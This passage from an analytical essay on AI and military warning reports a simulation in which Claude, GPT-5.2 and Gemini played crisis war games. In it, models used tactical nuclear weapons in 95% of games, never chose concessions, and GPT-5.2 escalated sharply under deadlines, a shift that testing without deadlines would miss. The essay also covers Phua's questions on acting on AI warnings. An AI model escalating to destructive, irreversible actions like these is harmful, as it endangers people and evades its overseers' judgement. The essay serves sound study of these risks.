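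The models made some of their worst mistakes when a game had a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2's restraint showed that its resolve was weakening. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional offensive just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. Israeli officers had made a similar mistake when they treated Hamas's restraint as evidence about what it would do next.

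Payne also counts a third game as a failure of prediction. Gemini noted that the "crying wolf" of its opponent, GPT-5.2, might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but it predicted only a nuclear threat, and all-out war followed. By Payne's account, though, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, and a random accident in the simulation turned it into an all-out attack. Gemini's prediction was therefore closer to GPT-5.2's choice than the outcome suggests.

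The simulation created these accidents by design. It sometimes replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen the original action knew. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. The opponent had no one in Petrov's role to question whether the apparent attack was a mistake.

Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of its games with one, mainly because it became much more willing to escalate. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have greatly underestimated its willingness to escalate. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

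The rules probably contributed to this. Territory shifted towards the side that escalated further, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of each scenario's story. No people played the same games, so we do not know whether they would have predicted better or escalated less. Newer models have since replaced all three of the models he tested.

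The simulation is good evidence that a model's behaviour can change sharply with its circumstances. We cannot infer from it how often an AI agent would start a real war, or how well it would recognize a surprise attack from a confusing file of secret reports.

### When warning comes before understanding

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan inaugurated a new president, China held military exercises around the island. Other governments had to consider how to respond before they knew whether the exercises were political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. Dennis Phua's commentary *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the episode to argue that AI may speed up warning more than understanding.

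Leaders may then take reasonable precautions that make the crisis worse. To the opponent, extra surveillance can look like a search for targets, and a defensive deployment like preparation for an attack. When the opponent responds, that seems to confirm the original warning.

AI could also speed up interpretation, so the gap may be smaller than Phua fears. But analysts can learn some things only by waiting to see what the opponent does next, and faster analysis does not shorten that wait. An agent that acts immediately gives up this evidence.

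Phua suggests asking, before acting on an AI warning, whether others can see the response, whether the state can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it rules out other options too soon. Governments could use these questions to decide which powers to give an agent. Camouflaging Soviet aircraft in 1941 would have raised little concern on any of them. Mobilizing Israel's reserves in 1973 would have been highly visible, but waiting was also dangerous. RSIS acknowledges this difficulty, but the questions do not show when speed matters more than caution.

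### Which causes would remain

| Cause | Case that shows it | Likely effect of AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected the information | Hamas's radio calls, 2023 | Smaller where staff are short; otherwise it remains | Strong that a limit exists; moderate for the gain |
| The leader has not decided | Possibly Putin, December 2021 | Better probabilities, but no certainty | Strong for the limit; moderate for the gain, from forecasts of other events |
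| The opponent deceives | Egypt's exercise, 1973 | Could help either side more | Weak: mostly argument, plus one simulation with false signals |
| The opponent reacts to preparations | Sadat's postponements might have been an example, but Syria caused the one in May 1973 | Remains, and may happen faster | Strong in theory; little direct evidence |
| Alerts are costly | Israel after the May 1973 alert | Fewer false alarms, but each alert still has a cost | Strong for the cost; weak for the size of the gain |
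| Leaders do not act on a warning | Stalin, 1941 | Remains with an AI analyst; an agent removes it, along with justified doubt | Strong for the problem; weak on how agents would behave |
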